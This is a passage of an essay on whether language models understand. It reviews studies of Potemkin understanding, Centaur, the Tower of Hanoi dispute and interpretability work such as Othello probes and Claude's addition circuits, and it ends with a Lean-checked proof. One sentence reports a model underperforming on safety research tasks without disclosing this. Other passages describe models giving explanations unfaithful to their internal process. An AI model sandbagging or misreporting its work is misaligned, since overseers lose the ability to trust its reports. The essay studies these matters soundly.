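The rule covers only the ways people might interpret a concept. If a model can misunderstand the concept in a way that no person would, it can pass the exam without understanding it. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that Potemkin is said to have built. Their idea gives a precise form to the earlier worry that the bar exam may not measure in GPT-4 what it measures in a law graduate.

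To look for such cases, they treated a correct definition as a keystone. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. Their definitions were right 94.2% of the time. Each model then had to use the concepts it had defined correctly by saying whether something was an example, producing an example that met certain conditions, and editing an example, for instance by completing a haiku with a section missing.

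| Task | Average error rate | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 28% | 24% | 33% |
| Producing examples | 40% | 23% | 62% |
| Editing examples | 40% | 29% | 52% |

Mancoridis and colleagues published a figure of 0.55 for classification, which is twice the error rate. They doubled it so that guessing would score 1. The table gives the actual share of wrong answers. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, halves the figures for all three tasks, although the researchers say they rescaled only classification.

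In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it had to write text that followed the scheme, it chose a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that the word didn't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues say that no human would give this combination of answers.

That is too strong. As the LessWrong critique points out, the study had no human participants for comparison, and students memorise definitions they can't apply, as Feynman's did. So a correct definition doesn't guarantee understanding, even in people. Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. In a further analysis, they required a model to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept, but its later answers were only modestly more reliable when it met this requirement. The models therefore had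 a gap between defining concepts and applying them, but without a human baseline we can't tell how unusual it was. Some of the classifications were also matters of judgement, such as whether one of 40 posts from a Reddit forum showed a particular psychological bias.

The researchers also tested whether each model's answers were consistent. They asked the model for an example of a concept, then asked it separately whether its answer was an example of that concept. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave contradictory answers almost a third of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which write out their reasoning before answering, did so only about 2% of the time.

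These reasoning models did worse in a second check, in which models graded their own answers to questions they had made up. o3-mini gave an unexpected grade about a third of the time. In one case, Claude wrote that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then did not agree with this when grading it. The two people share great-great-grandparents, so the answer was right and the mistake was in the grading. Mancoridis and colleagues count such mistakes as misunderstandings because, they argue, a grader who understood the concept wouldn't make them, but people who understand family trees often make careless mistakes about cousins.

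### Taking away the instructions

Binz and colleagues built Centaur by further training a version of Meta's Llama model to predict what people do in psychology experiments. According to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, the training data covered more than 10 million decisions by 60,000 people in 160 experiments. In one experiment, participants learn which kinds of tree grow well in two gardens, pressing I to plant a tree and J to reject it. Centaur reads the instructions and a record of what the participant has seen and done, then predicts the next key press. It predicted the choices of people it hadn't been trained on, and Binz and colleagues concluded that a single model might capture many aspects of human thinking.

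Liu and Ding asked whether Centaur was using the instructions. They took the four tasks on which it had best matched human behaviour and changed the input in three ways:

- They deleted the instructions but kept the record of the experiment.
- They deleted everything except the keys the participant had pressed.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to output J every time the marks that precede a choice appeared, whatever else the text contained.

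(Live Science describes the order as "Please choose option A", but the paper gives the version with J.)

The score for each prediction was its negative log-likelihood, −ln P, where P is the probability Centaur gave to the key the person pressed. Lower scores are better, so a probability of 0.8, which scores 0.22, beats a probability of 0.5, which scores 0.69. The score measures how well Centaur predicted people, not whether it solved the tasks.

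Centaur still predicted people's choices better than psychologists' specialised models on all four tasks when it had no instructions or was told to output J. When it had only the key presses, it beat them on only two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial patterns, such as whether people tend to repeat their last choice or switch.

The key-press result is good evidence that Centaur can use such patterns. The order to output J is a weaker test than it looks, because the record that followed it still showed the participant's real key presses, including keys other than J. Centaur was trained to predict people's behavior, and a good predictor would notice that this person wasn't obeying the order. A psychologist who had to guess the next key might well ignore the order too.

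Centaur also predicted people significantly better with the original instructions than with any of the altered inputs, so it was using something in the original text. Liu and Ding suggest it may have done better because that text resembled its training data. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that the results shift the burden of proof but don't refute the wider project. This seems fair for Centaur, but the results have little bearing on chatbots, which developers train to follow instructions rather than to predict which key a participant will press.

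### When explanation and success come apart

We usually expect someone who can explain why a method works to be good at using it. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tested whether this holds for language models in two engineering tasks. One was compiler optimisation, which means choosing how to translate a program into machine instructions so that it runs well. The other was choosing the settings that control how a neural network learns. Computers measured the results, so a persuasive explanation couldn't improve a model's success score.

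An explanation counted as grounded if the cause it named matched the changes in the measurements. In the task where the models could observe little of what caused the results, their actions succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were grounded. In the task where they could observe more, their explanations were grounded 30 points more often than their actions succeeded. The difference between the two rates therefore shifted by 61 points between tasks, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 33 to 91.

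The explanations were coherent in both tasks, so a reader couldn't have told from the prose which ones were wrong. Chacón Sartori borrows the philosopher Peter Lipton's distinction between "lovely" explanations, which are simple and satisfying, and "likely" ones, which are probably true. Training that rewards text people like could make a model better at producing lovely explanations without making them more likely to be true.

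People, too, can do something well and explain it badly, or the reverse. A baker may know how long to knead dough and be wrong about what kneading does. A doctor may understand a fatal disease and be unable to cure it, so failing to fix a problem doesn't show that someone misunderstands it. The more worrying possibility is that a model's explanation has nothing to do with what it does. Chacón Sartori therefore argues that we should credit a system with understanding only if its actions are properly based on its explanations. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly diagnosed a rare neurological disease but gave incoherent reasoning. Its diagnosis would fail this requirement unless the model had better reasons than the ones it gave.

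### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the other n − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one:

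minimum number of moves = 2ⁿ − 1

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used this and three other puzzles to test o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from R1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Researchers can make such puzzles harder step by step without changing the rules. The reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but beyond a certain size they all failed almost every time. On the Tower of Hanoi, their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. As the puzzles approached this size, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them the method for solving the puzzle hardly helped. The researchers concluded that the models lacked problem-solving abilities that generalise.

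In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Claude Opus largely wrote, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests. In the River Crossing puzzle, actors and their agents cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present. Shojaee and colleagues marked models wrong for not solving impossible versions with six or more pairs and a three-seat boat. Lawsen also pointed out that a model sometimes stopped partway through a long list of moves and wrote that it was doing so to keep the answer short. Several models were highly accurate when asked for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

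Shojaee and colleagues accepted part of this. In a revised version, they dropped River Crossing with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks. But they replied that models mostly failed River Crossing with three or more pairs, though the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves. In the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, models typically made their first illegal move at around move 40 of 255, long before they could have run out of space.

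They also objected to letting models write programs. Standard solutions to the Tower of Hanoi are probably in the training data, so a model could write one from memory. This is a good reason to use a less famous puzzle. They cited the Chinese room to show that someone can use a tool without understanding the problem. But the man in the room could also follow rules for moving disks by hand, so by Searle's argument, even a perfect score on their own test would not show understanding.

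We should also expect a sudden collapse if a model has learned the method but occasionally slips in applying it. If the slips are independent, the chance of a perfect score falls quickly as the number of moves grows, as it does with a run of questions from a judge.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no slips if each move is 99% reliable | If each move is 99.9% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
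| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

But a constant rate of slips doesn't fit all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. In River Crossing, it went wrong after about four moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains fewer examples of River Crossing. If so, some of the model's success with the disks came from partial memorisation, whereas Block imagined a complete table. Memorisation is rarely the full explanation, though, and Lin (2026) warns in *Six misconceptions about large language models* against treating everything a model writes as copied text.

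Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, starting each time from the current position, so that no single answer had to be long. The model still had trouble at around eight disks. It reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat, but had much more difficulty with five pairs and three seats, where few sequences of moves work. So the length of the answer can't explain all the failures, and "collapse" beyond a certain size describes the River Crossing results poorly.

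Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tried to separate knowing what to do from doing it. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and then named one word after another. The models had to keep a running total of the numbers, which takes no planning or outside knowledge. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best of those that answered without reasoning, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. These models also made more mistakes when the conversation already contained some. Reasoning models didn't have this weakness. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one go, and Claude 4 Sonnet could carry out 432.

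Later that year, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had a system of language models solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used a fresh call to a model for each move and repeated it until one answer was k votes ahead. If the right move has probability p, and there is only one rival, it wins the vote with probability:

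1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

If p is 0.99 and k is 4, the vote goes wrong about once in 100 million moves, and the chance of completing the puzzle without a mistake is about 99%. The researchers needed only relatively small models that didn't reason in writing first.

Voting removes random errors, but if a model had misunderstood the rules and chose an illegal move most often, voting would make that move more likely to be selected. The result is therefore good evidence that the models could usually identify the right next move, but it doesn't show whether they could have planned the solution, because the researchers had already divided the task into single moves.

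### Why failure doesn't prove inability

Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker can do, from performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. A tired person may lose track of a long sentence they are able to understand. Most people would probably make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves of the Tower of Hanoi, but we wouldn't conclude that they don't understand the puzzle.

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf argue that people often forget this distinction when they judge language models. They call the result anthropocentric bias and describe two forms of it. One is assuming that a model lacks an ability because it failed a test, when something else about the test may have caused the failure. The other is denying that a model has an ability because it doesn't do the task the way people do.

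The question of whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical illustrates the first form. Futrell and Mahowald point out that it would confuse many fluent English speakers. They add that a model might use different processes to answer questions about grammar and to write ordinary sentences. If so, a wrong answer would be poor evidence about the grammar it uses in writing.

Someone could abuse the distinction by explaining away every failure as a slip. A claim that a model has a hidden ability needs its own evidence, and one way to get it is to remove the supposed obstacle and test the model again. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) did this in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, using short stories about what people know. In such a story, a shopper might pick up a sealed bag of crisps that has mould inside. The researchers asked what the person knew and,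 separately, what they would do next.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, was right about what people knew 99.4% of the time but about what they would do only 28.9% of the time. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have scored 50%. Scoring well below that means the model must have been making the same kind of mistake repeatedly, perhaps by predicting that people would act on facts they didn't know. When the researchers reminded it of the person's state of mind, its score rose to 63.2%, and brief extra training on a related question raised it to 69.7%.

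So the original score understated what the model could do, but 69.7% is still not very good when guessing scores 50%. When the researchers gave Llama worked examples, it got better at predicting behaviour, but its accuracy at judging the behaviour fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. Saxena and colleagues caution that a model that improves with help may not have had the knowledge all along, and one that doesn't improve may still be capable.

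Most of the models in these studies are now old. Nobody seems to have repeated the Potemkin or Apple experiments on the leading models of 2026, so their error rates are weak evidence about those models. Some later studies find similar gaps in somewhat newer models. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compared how well models judged whether an answer was acceptable with how well they listed all the acceptable answers. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 and a Claude Opus model scored 0.93 to 0.96 at judging. On one kind of problem, GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower at listing and Opus 0.08 lower, and both had large gaps on computer code. People also find it easier to recognise the capitals of Africa than to list them, so this gap isn't in itself a sign of imitation.

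*Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on tasks in the video game Minecraft. The models succeeded 21% to 26% of the time on their own, and 59% to 64% with a hint and further help. The study attributes the remaining failures to difficulty in applying knowledge. But it measured that difficulty by subtracting the success rate from 100%, so failures with any other cause would be included too.

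Performance can also fall short of competence for reasons other than difficulty. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research tasks and that its output did not disclose this.

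## What the inside of a language model shows

Behaviour alone often can't show whether a model lacks an ability or has it and failed to use it. If Block was right that intelligence depends on the processes behind behaviour, we should look at those processes, which is easier in language models than in brains. Researchers can record every number a model computes, change some of them, and run the model again to see what happens.

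### Reading and altering internal states

At each stage of its computation, a model has a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. We can think of each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain that models seem to represent things as directions in this space. For example, the further a point lies in one direction, the more strongly the model represents a particular bridge. Researchers call these directions features.

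One way to look for a feature is to train a separate program, a probe, to predict from the activations whether something is present in the input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates a weighted sum:

score = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights the probe has learned, and b is a constant. A positive score means the probe predicts that the feature is present.

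A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations. They can strengthen a feature (steering) or switch off part of the network (ablation). In Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, researchers found a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When they set it to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge.

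### A board that the network never saw

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and every trapped disc changes colour. A list of past moves therefore doesn't directly show which discs are now black and which are white.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each move was a single token naming a square, and the model never received the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games can't explain this. The researchers also removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the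 four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games, and the error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's activations. The best probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time, whereas similar probes on an untrained network were wrong about 26% of the time. They also altered the activations so that one disc on the internal board changed colour. If the network was using this board, it should now predict the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Its predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the predictions had not changed. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, which can't have appeared in the network's training data.

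These probes were themselves small neural networks, so, as *Agentic Large Language Models* points out, they may have computed the board state themselves instead of reading it from the model. Linear probes, which can compute much less, had failed to recover the board. Neel Nanda and colleagues solved this problem in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) by looking for "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty". Linear probes could then read the board almost perfectly. The network represented each disc from the point of view of the player whose turn it was.

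A probe can also score well because its target is obvious from the input. Anyone can tell which Othello squares are occupied from the list of moves, for example, without tracking any colours. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore compares a probe's score with a floor, which is what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best that anyone could do with the full input:

share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

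A score of 0.6 means that the probe recovered only a quarter of what the simple inputs leave out if the floor is 0.5 and the ceiling is 0.9, but 86% if the floor is 0 and the ceiling is 0.7. Garg rechecked four well-known claims about what language models represent, including the one about Othello. Some held up, while the text itself largely explained others. The case for the Othello board doesn't depend on probe scores alone, because altering the board inside the network changed its predictions.

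The Othello result has also been found in other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of Llama and Mistral, on the game and found that all of them learned the layout of the board.

The AI researcher Andrew Ng took the Othello work to show that language models build world models, and linked this to a qualified form of understanding. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts this if "understanding" means having and using a representation of the board, but argues that calling it a world model doesn't justify any broader claim. Freeborn's *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) helpfully specifies the target of understanding as how moves change the board and which moves are legal. The network has a good inner model of both, but it was trained only on random moves, so we have no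 reason to think it understood how to win.

### From memorised sums to a general method

The network that learned modular addition is a clearer case of a general method replacing memorised answers. Beckmann and Queloz report that Nanda and another group of colleagues trained it on sums that wrap round at 113, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. The network soon got all its training examples right but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose sharply to nearly 100%.

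The researchers followed the change by ablating parts of the network at various points in training. They switched off the parts that carried out the general method, to see how well the network did from memory, and then switched off everything else instead, to see how well it did with the general method alone. The general method had been developing gradually since well before the scores on new sums improved. Those scores rose once training had removed the memorised answers, which happened because the researchers penalised large weights. Without that penalty, the sudden improvement didn't occur.

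The network treats numbers as positions on a circle with 113 steps. To add two numbers, it combines their rotations, so that going past 112 brings it back to 0 automatically. It does this with a rule from trigonometry, in which A and B are the angles for the two numbers:

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

It then gives each possible answer c a score that depends on how far c is from the correct position:

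score(c) = cos(360° × k × (a + b − c) / 113)

Here a and b are the numbers to be added, and k is how many times faster than the basic circle this one turns. The correct answer scores 1 on every circle, but on the basic circle its neighbours score 0.998, which is too close to distinguish reliably. A faster circle separates the neighbours but gives high scores to some numbers that are far away. The network therefore adds up the scores from several circles, so that only the correct answer scores high on all of them. The table shows this for 55 + 71, using two speeds I chose for illustration.

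| Possible answer | Basic circle (k = 1) | Faster circle (k = 40) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 12 or 14 | 0.998 | −0.61 | 0.39 |
| 10 or 16 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.91 |
| 78 | −0.89 | 0.998 | 0.11 |

With two circles, 10 and 16 still come a close second. The trained network used five, which leaves a safer margin.

This method works for all 12,769 possible sums, including those the network had never seen. A lookup table could give the same answers, so researchers could only tell that the network was calculating them by looking inside it. But the network was tiny and had one task, and a model trained on text from the internet might never need such a tidy method.

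Some larger models do have general methods. Queloz and Beckmann describe research on Llama-3.1-8B, which uses the same 28 neurons for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. To find the month eight months after June, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

### How Claude adds, and how it says it adds

Large models represent far more concepts than they have neurons, so a single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by training a "replacement model" that imitates parts of the original using features that are easier to interpret. They then graphed which features activated which others on the way to an answer. The replacement is only an approximation. The best one for a small test model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the prompts they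 tried. The graph is therefore a hypothesis, which researchers test by changing the corresponding features in the original model.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two routes that run in parallel:

- One route estimates the size of the answer. It combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" and concludes that the sum is near 92.
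- The other looks only at the last digits. It has memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, which is correct.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. Its reply described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. Schools teach addition this way, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used this method. They suggest that it learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do them through a separate process that no text describes.

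The explanation is therefore almost no evidence of how the model adds, because a model can produce it whether or not it carries the 1. It is still a good argument that the answer is 95, because anyone can check the steps. The doctor with a perplexing case can likewise use a model's explanation as an argument if she can check each step against what she knows. If she can't, and trusts the diagnosis because the model seems to have reasoned carefully, she is relying on the explanation as a report of what happened inside the model.

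Explanations that a model writes before it answers may be better evidence of its internal process, because they become part of the input it uses to produce the answer. But Lindsey and colleagues warn that this written reasoning often misrepresents the process too.

The false explanation doesn't show that the model is bad at addition or that it relies on memorised sentences. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active when the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* in a list of references, although the text didn't mention addition. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed to 1998.

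### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to distinguish three tiers of understanding, each of which consists in seeing a different kind of connection.

*Conceptual understanding* means connecting different appearances of the same thing. The main example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature, because it responds to the bridge however someone describes it, responds most strongly only to that bridge, and affects what the model writes. Another feature responds to the word "eye" in several languages, to the colon in the smiley ":)", and to computer code that draws eyes.

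*State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts in ways that match the facts. Some of these facts are fixed, such as the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball. Others change, and the Othello network shows that a model can keep track of them. Lindsey and colleagues found another example when they asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model activated features for Texas before it answered "Austin", and when the researchers replaced these with features for California, it answered "Sacramento".

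*Principled understanding* connects many facts through a rule that explains them all, such as the method for modular addition. The network couldn't change this method after training ended, so the method is no evidence that a model can discover a new principle while working on an unfamiliar problem. Beckmann and Queloz treat discovering new principles in this way as a further ability.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under her right ribs, and asked which other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances. Their graph of the model's computation showed that the patient's symptoms activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the question never mentioned, and that these activated features for its other symptoms. This suggests that the model did not simply produce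 words that often occur with those in the question. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct problem, the other diagnosis it had represented.

This is much better evidence of understanding than the answer alone, since it shows the model connecting symptoms through a disease, roughly as a doctor would. But it is a textbook case, and Lindsey and colleagues say it doesn't justify trusting models without a medical expert. In a harder case, it was less clear how the model reached its answer.

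This evidence matters most on a model-based account of understanding. It will not persuade someone who thinks understanding requires experience, and Searle could say that researchers have found only more syntax.

### Many mechanisms of uneven quality

In their 2026 paper, Queloz and Beckmann argue that we should not expect to find a model's understanding of a subject in one place. They compare a model to a jury that is replaced every morning. Each new panel reads the earlier panels' notes and adds its own. Some jurors are experts, while others judge witnesses by their manner. Nobody is in charge, but the jury must deliver one verdict at the end.

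Mechanisms in a model can similarly help, replace or override one another. Neither of the two routes for 36 + 59 gives the answer alone. When GPT-2 completes "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", several components can supply "Mary", and if researchers suppress one, others compensate. In other models, researchers found a mechanism that correctly distinguished logically valid arguments from invalid ones, but mechanisms that responded to how plausible an argument sounded could outweigh it.

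This makes both success and failure harder to interpret. GPT-2 learned to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones partly by using actors' names, and changing a name often reversed its classification. Some models that failed to match brackets in computer code already had a reliable mechanism for doing so. When researchers strengthened that mechanism, accuracy rose from about zero to nearly 100%.

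A model's failures can be misleading evidence about what it has learned. One model trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan almost always predicted legal turns, but its routes sometimes implied streets that couldn't exist, and it did badly when researchers forced it to take detours. The researchers concluded that it had nothing like a true map of the city. Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague later recovered an accurate map from its activations and traced the mistakes to the part of the model that tracked the taxi's position on the map.

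In people, being able to do something, explain it, spot mistakes in it and say what would happen if things were different tend to go together, so we reasonably take one ability as a sign of the others. Queloz and Beckmann argue that this inference is much riskier for models because a separate mechanism may support each ability. Claude's addition is one example. Another is GPT-4o's poem, which contained a bad rhyme even though the model could define the rhyme scheme and spot a bad rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues treated this as a sign that the model's understanding was an illusion. Queloz and Beckmann reply that the model may have had the relevant knowledge in a form that didn't control what it wrote.

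They acknowledge that people can also have one ability without a related one, and that many people discover how little they know about a familiar device when they try to explain it. Their evidence is a collection of examples, mostly from small or older models, and doesn't measure how much more often this happens in models than in people. It still shows that a doctor shouldn't assume a model can treat a disease just because it can explain the disease.

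Beckmann and Queloz earlier argued that a model's shortcuts make it less trustworthy than a mind that looks for a few unifying principles. The 2026 paper is more favourable to shortcuts. A rough estimate is a bad way to add on its own, but it works well when combined with a rule for the last digit. So finding a shortcut inside a model doesn't show that the model lacks understanding. Researchers who find one good mechanism also haven't shown that the model always uses it.

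They therefore propose that a model understands what it is doing in a particular case if its output comes from "sound circuitry". This means internal mechanisms that match the subject's relevant structure well enough to give reliable answers. The case must activate these mechanisms, the model must apply them correctly, and they must control the output. A model can then have a deep understanding that doesn't reliably control what it does, like the student whose brain encodes Newton's law but who keeps misapplying it.

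This account is useful for identifying what could go wrong, but it seems too generous as a definition of understanding. A pocket calculator has mechanisms that match the structure of arithmetic and always control its output, yet few people would say it understands addition. Queloz and Beckmann could reply that its understanding is real but very narrow. It seems more natural to say they have described what makes an output trustworthy, which is part of what we want from understanding.

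### Can we avoid the word?

Some critics say that we should stop talking about understanding and describe models in purely mathematical terms. Queloz and Beckmann reply with what they call the reintroduction argument:

1. A doctor has to decide which of a model's outputs to trust.
2. A mathematical description of the model applies equally well to its good and bad answers, so it doesn't help her decide.
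3. If she says that both kinds of answer come from pattern-matching, she still has to separate patterns that follow the causes of disease from patterns in the wording.
4. To draw that distinction, she must ask the questions that accounts of understanding ask, such as whether the model's answers would change if the causes did, and whether they fit together.
5. So she has brought back the idea of understanding, whatever she calls it.

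She could avoid this by relying on the model's record in similar cases only if she knew which cases were similar, and that depends on the disease she is trying to diagnose.

The argument is convincing for open-ended advice, but not for every machine we trust. Doctors trust blood tests without asking whether the machine understands blood. They can do this because a blood test does the same narrow task each time, so its record on past samples is a good guide to the next one. A language model answers questions that nobody has tested it on, so its past record is a weaker guide.

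It also brings back less than some people mean by understanding. A critic can agree that some models follow the causes of disease and still deny that the models experience anything or know what their words mean. Queloz and Beckmann accept that the idea may return only as a "recognisable descendent" of the original. That is enough to show that the doctor's question is worth asking, but the critic can still refuse to call what the models have "understanding".

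### "It only predicts the next word"

Most of the computing used to train language models still goes into predicting the next word, but developers now also train them on human ratings and on tasks with answers that a program can check, as Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) point out in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*. Many people argue that language models can't understand anything because they only predict the next word, which is a partly outdated description of how they are trained.

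The more important problem is that a training goal doesn't determine how a system achieves it. Like Keller and Eisenmann, Hussain and colleagues compare training with evolution, joking that by the same reasoning people are "just next-child producers". Evolution produced bacteria as well as people, so the comparison shows only that a simple goal can lead to very different results. To find out whether models think, we have to look at what training produced.

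The network that learned modular addition is a direct example of this. Its training goal stayed the same, but it relied on memorised sums early in training and calculated the answers later. Knowing the goal therefore wasn't enough to tell which method it was using.

A language model can plan more than one word ahead even though it produces one word at a time. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude write a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before Claude began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active, and changing these features changed how the line was likely to end. The researchers found such features in about half of the poems they studied.

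*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), a letter published in *Nature* in April, gives a more careful version of the objection. Chen, Belkin and colleagues had argued that we should judge people and models by the same evidence. Vannacci replies that only the human mind is a black box. We don't fully know how the brain produces intelligent behaviour, and we have no rival explanation for it. But people built language models and know their operating principle, the statistical optimisation of token prediction. Vannacci thinks this principle is enough to explain what models do without reference to understanding, and that to establish that a machine had general intelligence, we would need behaviour that its known mechanism couldn't fully account for.

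Hussain and colleagues wrote before this letter appeared, but their argument applies to it. Developers trained the model to predict tokens, but that doesn't describe the mechanism that training produced. The Othello network, for example, was a token predictor that also kept track of a board. Anthropic's post *tracing the thoughts of a large language model* says that models develop their own strategies during training, and that their developers don't understand how they do most of what they do. Vannacci accepts that a model's complexity makes its steps hard to retrace, but treats this as a practical difficulty. It matters more than that, because we could tell from those steps whether a model was reciting, following surface cues or using an inner model of the subject.

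Vannacci's standard of evidence would also be impossible for any machine to meet. If a complete account of a mechanism ruled out understanding, a complete science of the brain would show that people don't understand anything either. Vannacci could answer that people are intelligent by definition, because our concept of intelligence comes from them, but then it would make no difference whether the brain is a black box.

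Vannacci's letter is still right that, as Maudlin also points out, we know where a model's fluency came from. This gives us a rival explanation that we don't have for people. Whether it is correct depends on which mechanisms produced a particular answer, and Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying view of those mechanisms for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

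## Work that can be checked without trusting the prose

Researchers often can't trace how a language model reached an answer, but in some fields they can still check the answer. If a model writes that 8,051 is 83 times 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers, however confident the surrounding sentences sound. Mathematicians can now check very long proofs in much the same way, using a programming language called Lean.

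On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code, without a version in ordinary prose. A day later, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the developers of Lean and its main library certified that the proof was correct.

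The Riemann Hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it by supposing that each whole number x above 1 has a probability of 1/ln x of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. This predicts about 78,627 primes up to a million. The actual count is 78,498, about 130 fewer. The hypothesis implies that the error in the predicted count up to n never grows much faster than √n, which is 1,000 when n is a million. Mathematicians had known since 1896 that the prediction is right on average, but they couldn't rule out much larger errors.

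### What Lean checks

To prove something in Lean, an author states a theorem and then derives it in steps small enough for a computer to check. A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even might go like this:

a = 2m and b = 2n, so a + b = 2m + 2n = 2(m + n)

Each step follows from the definition of "even" or from a rule of arithmetic. If the last expression were 2mn, the check would fail, however well the author had explained the step. A small program called the kernel checks the steps, starting from a few basic axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts this strict, literal kind of computation with the statistical kind that language models perform.

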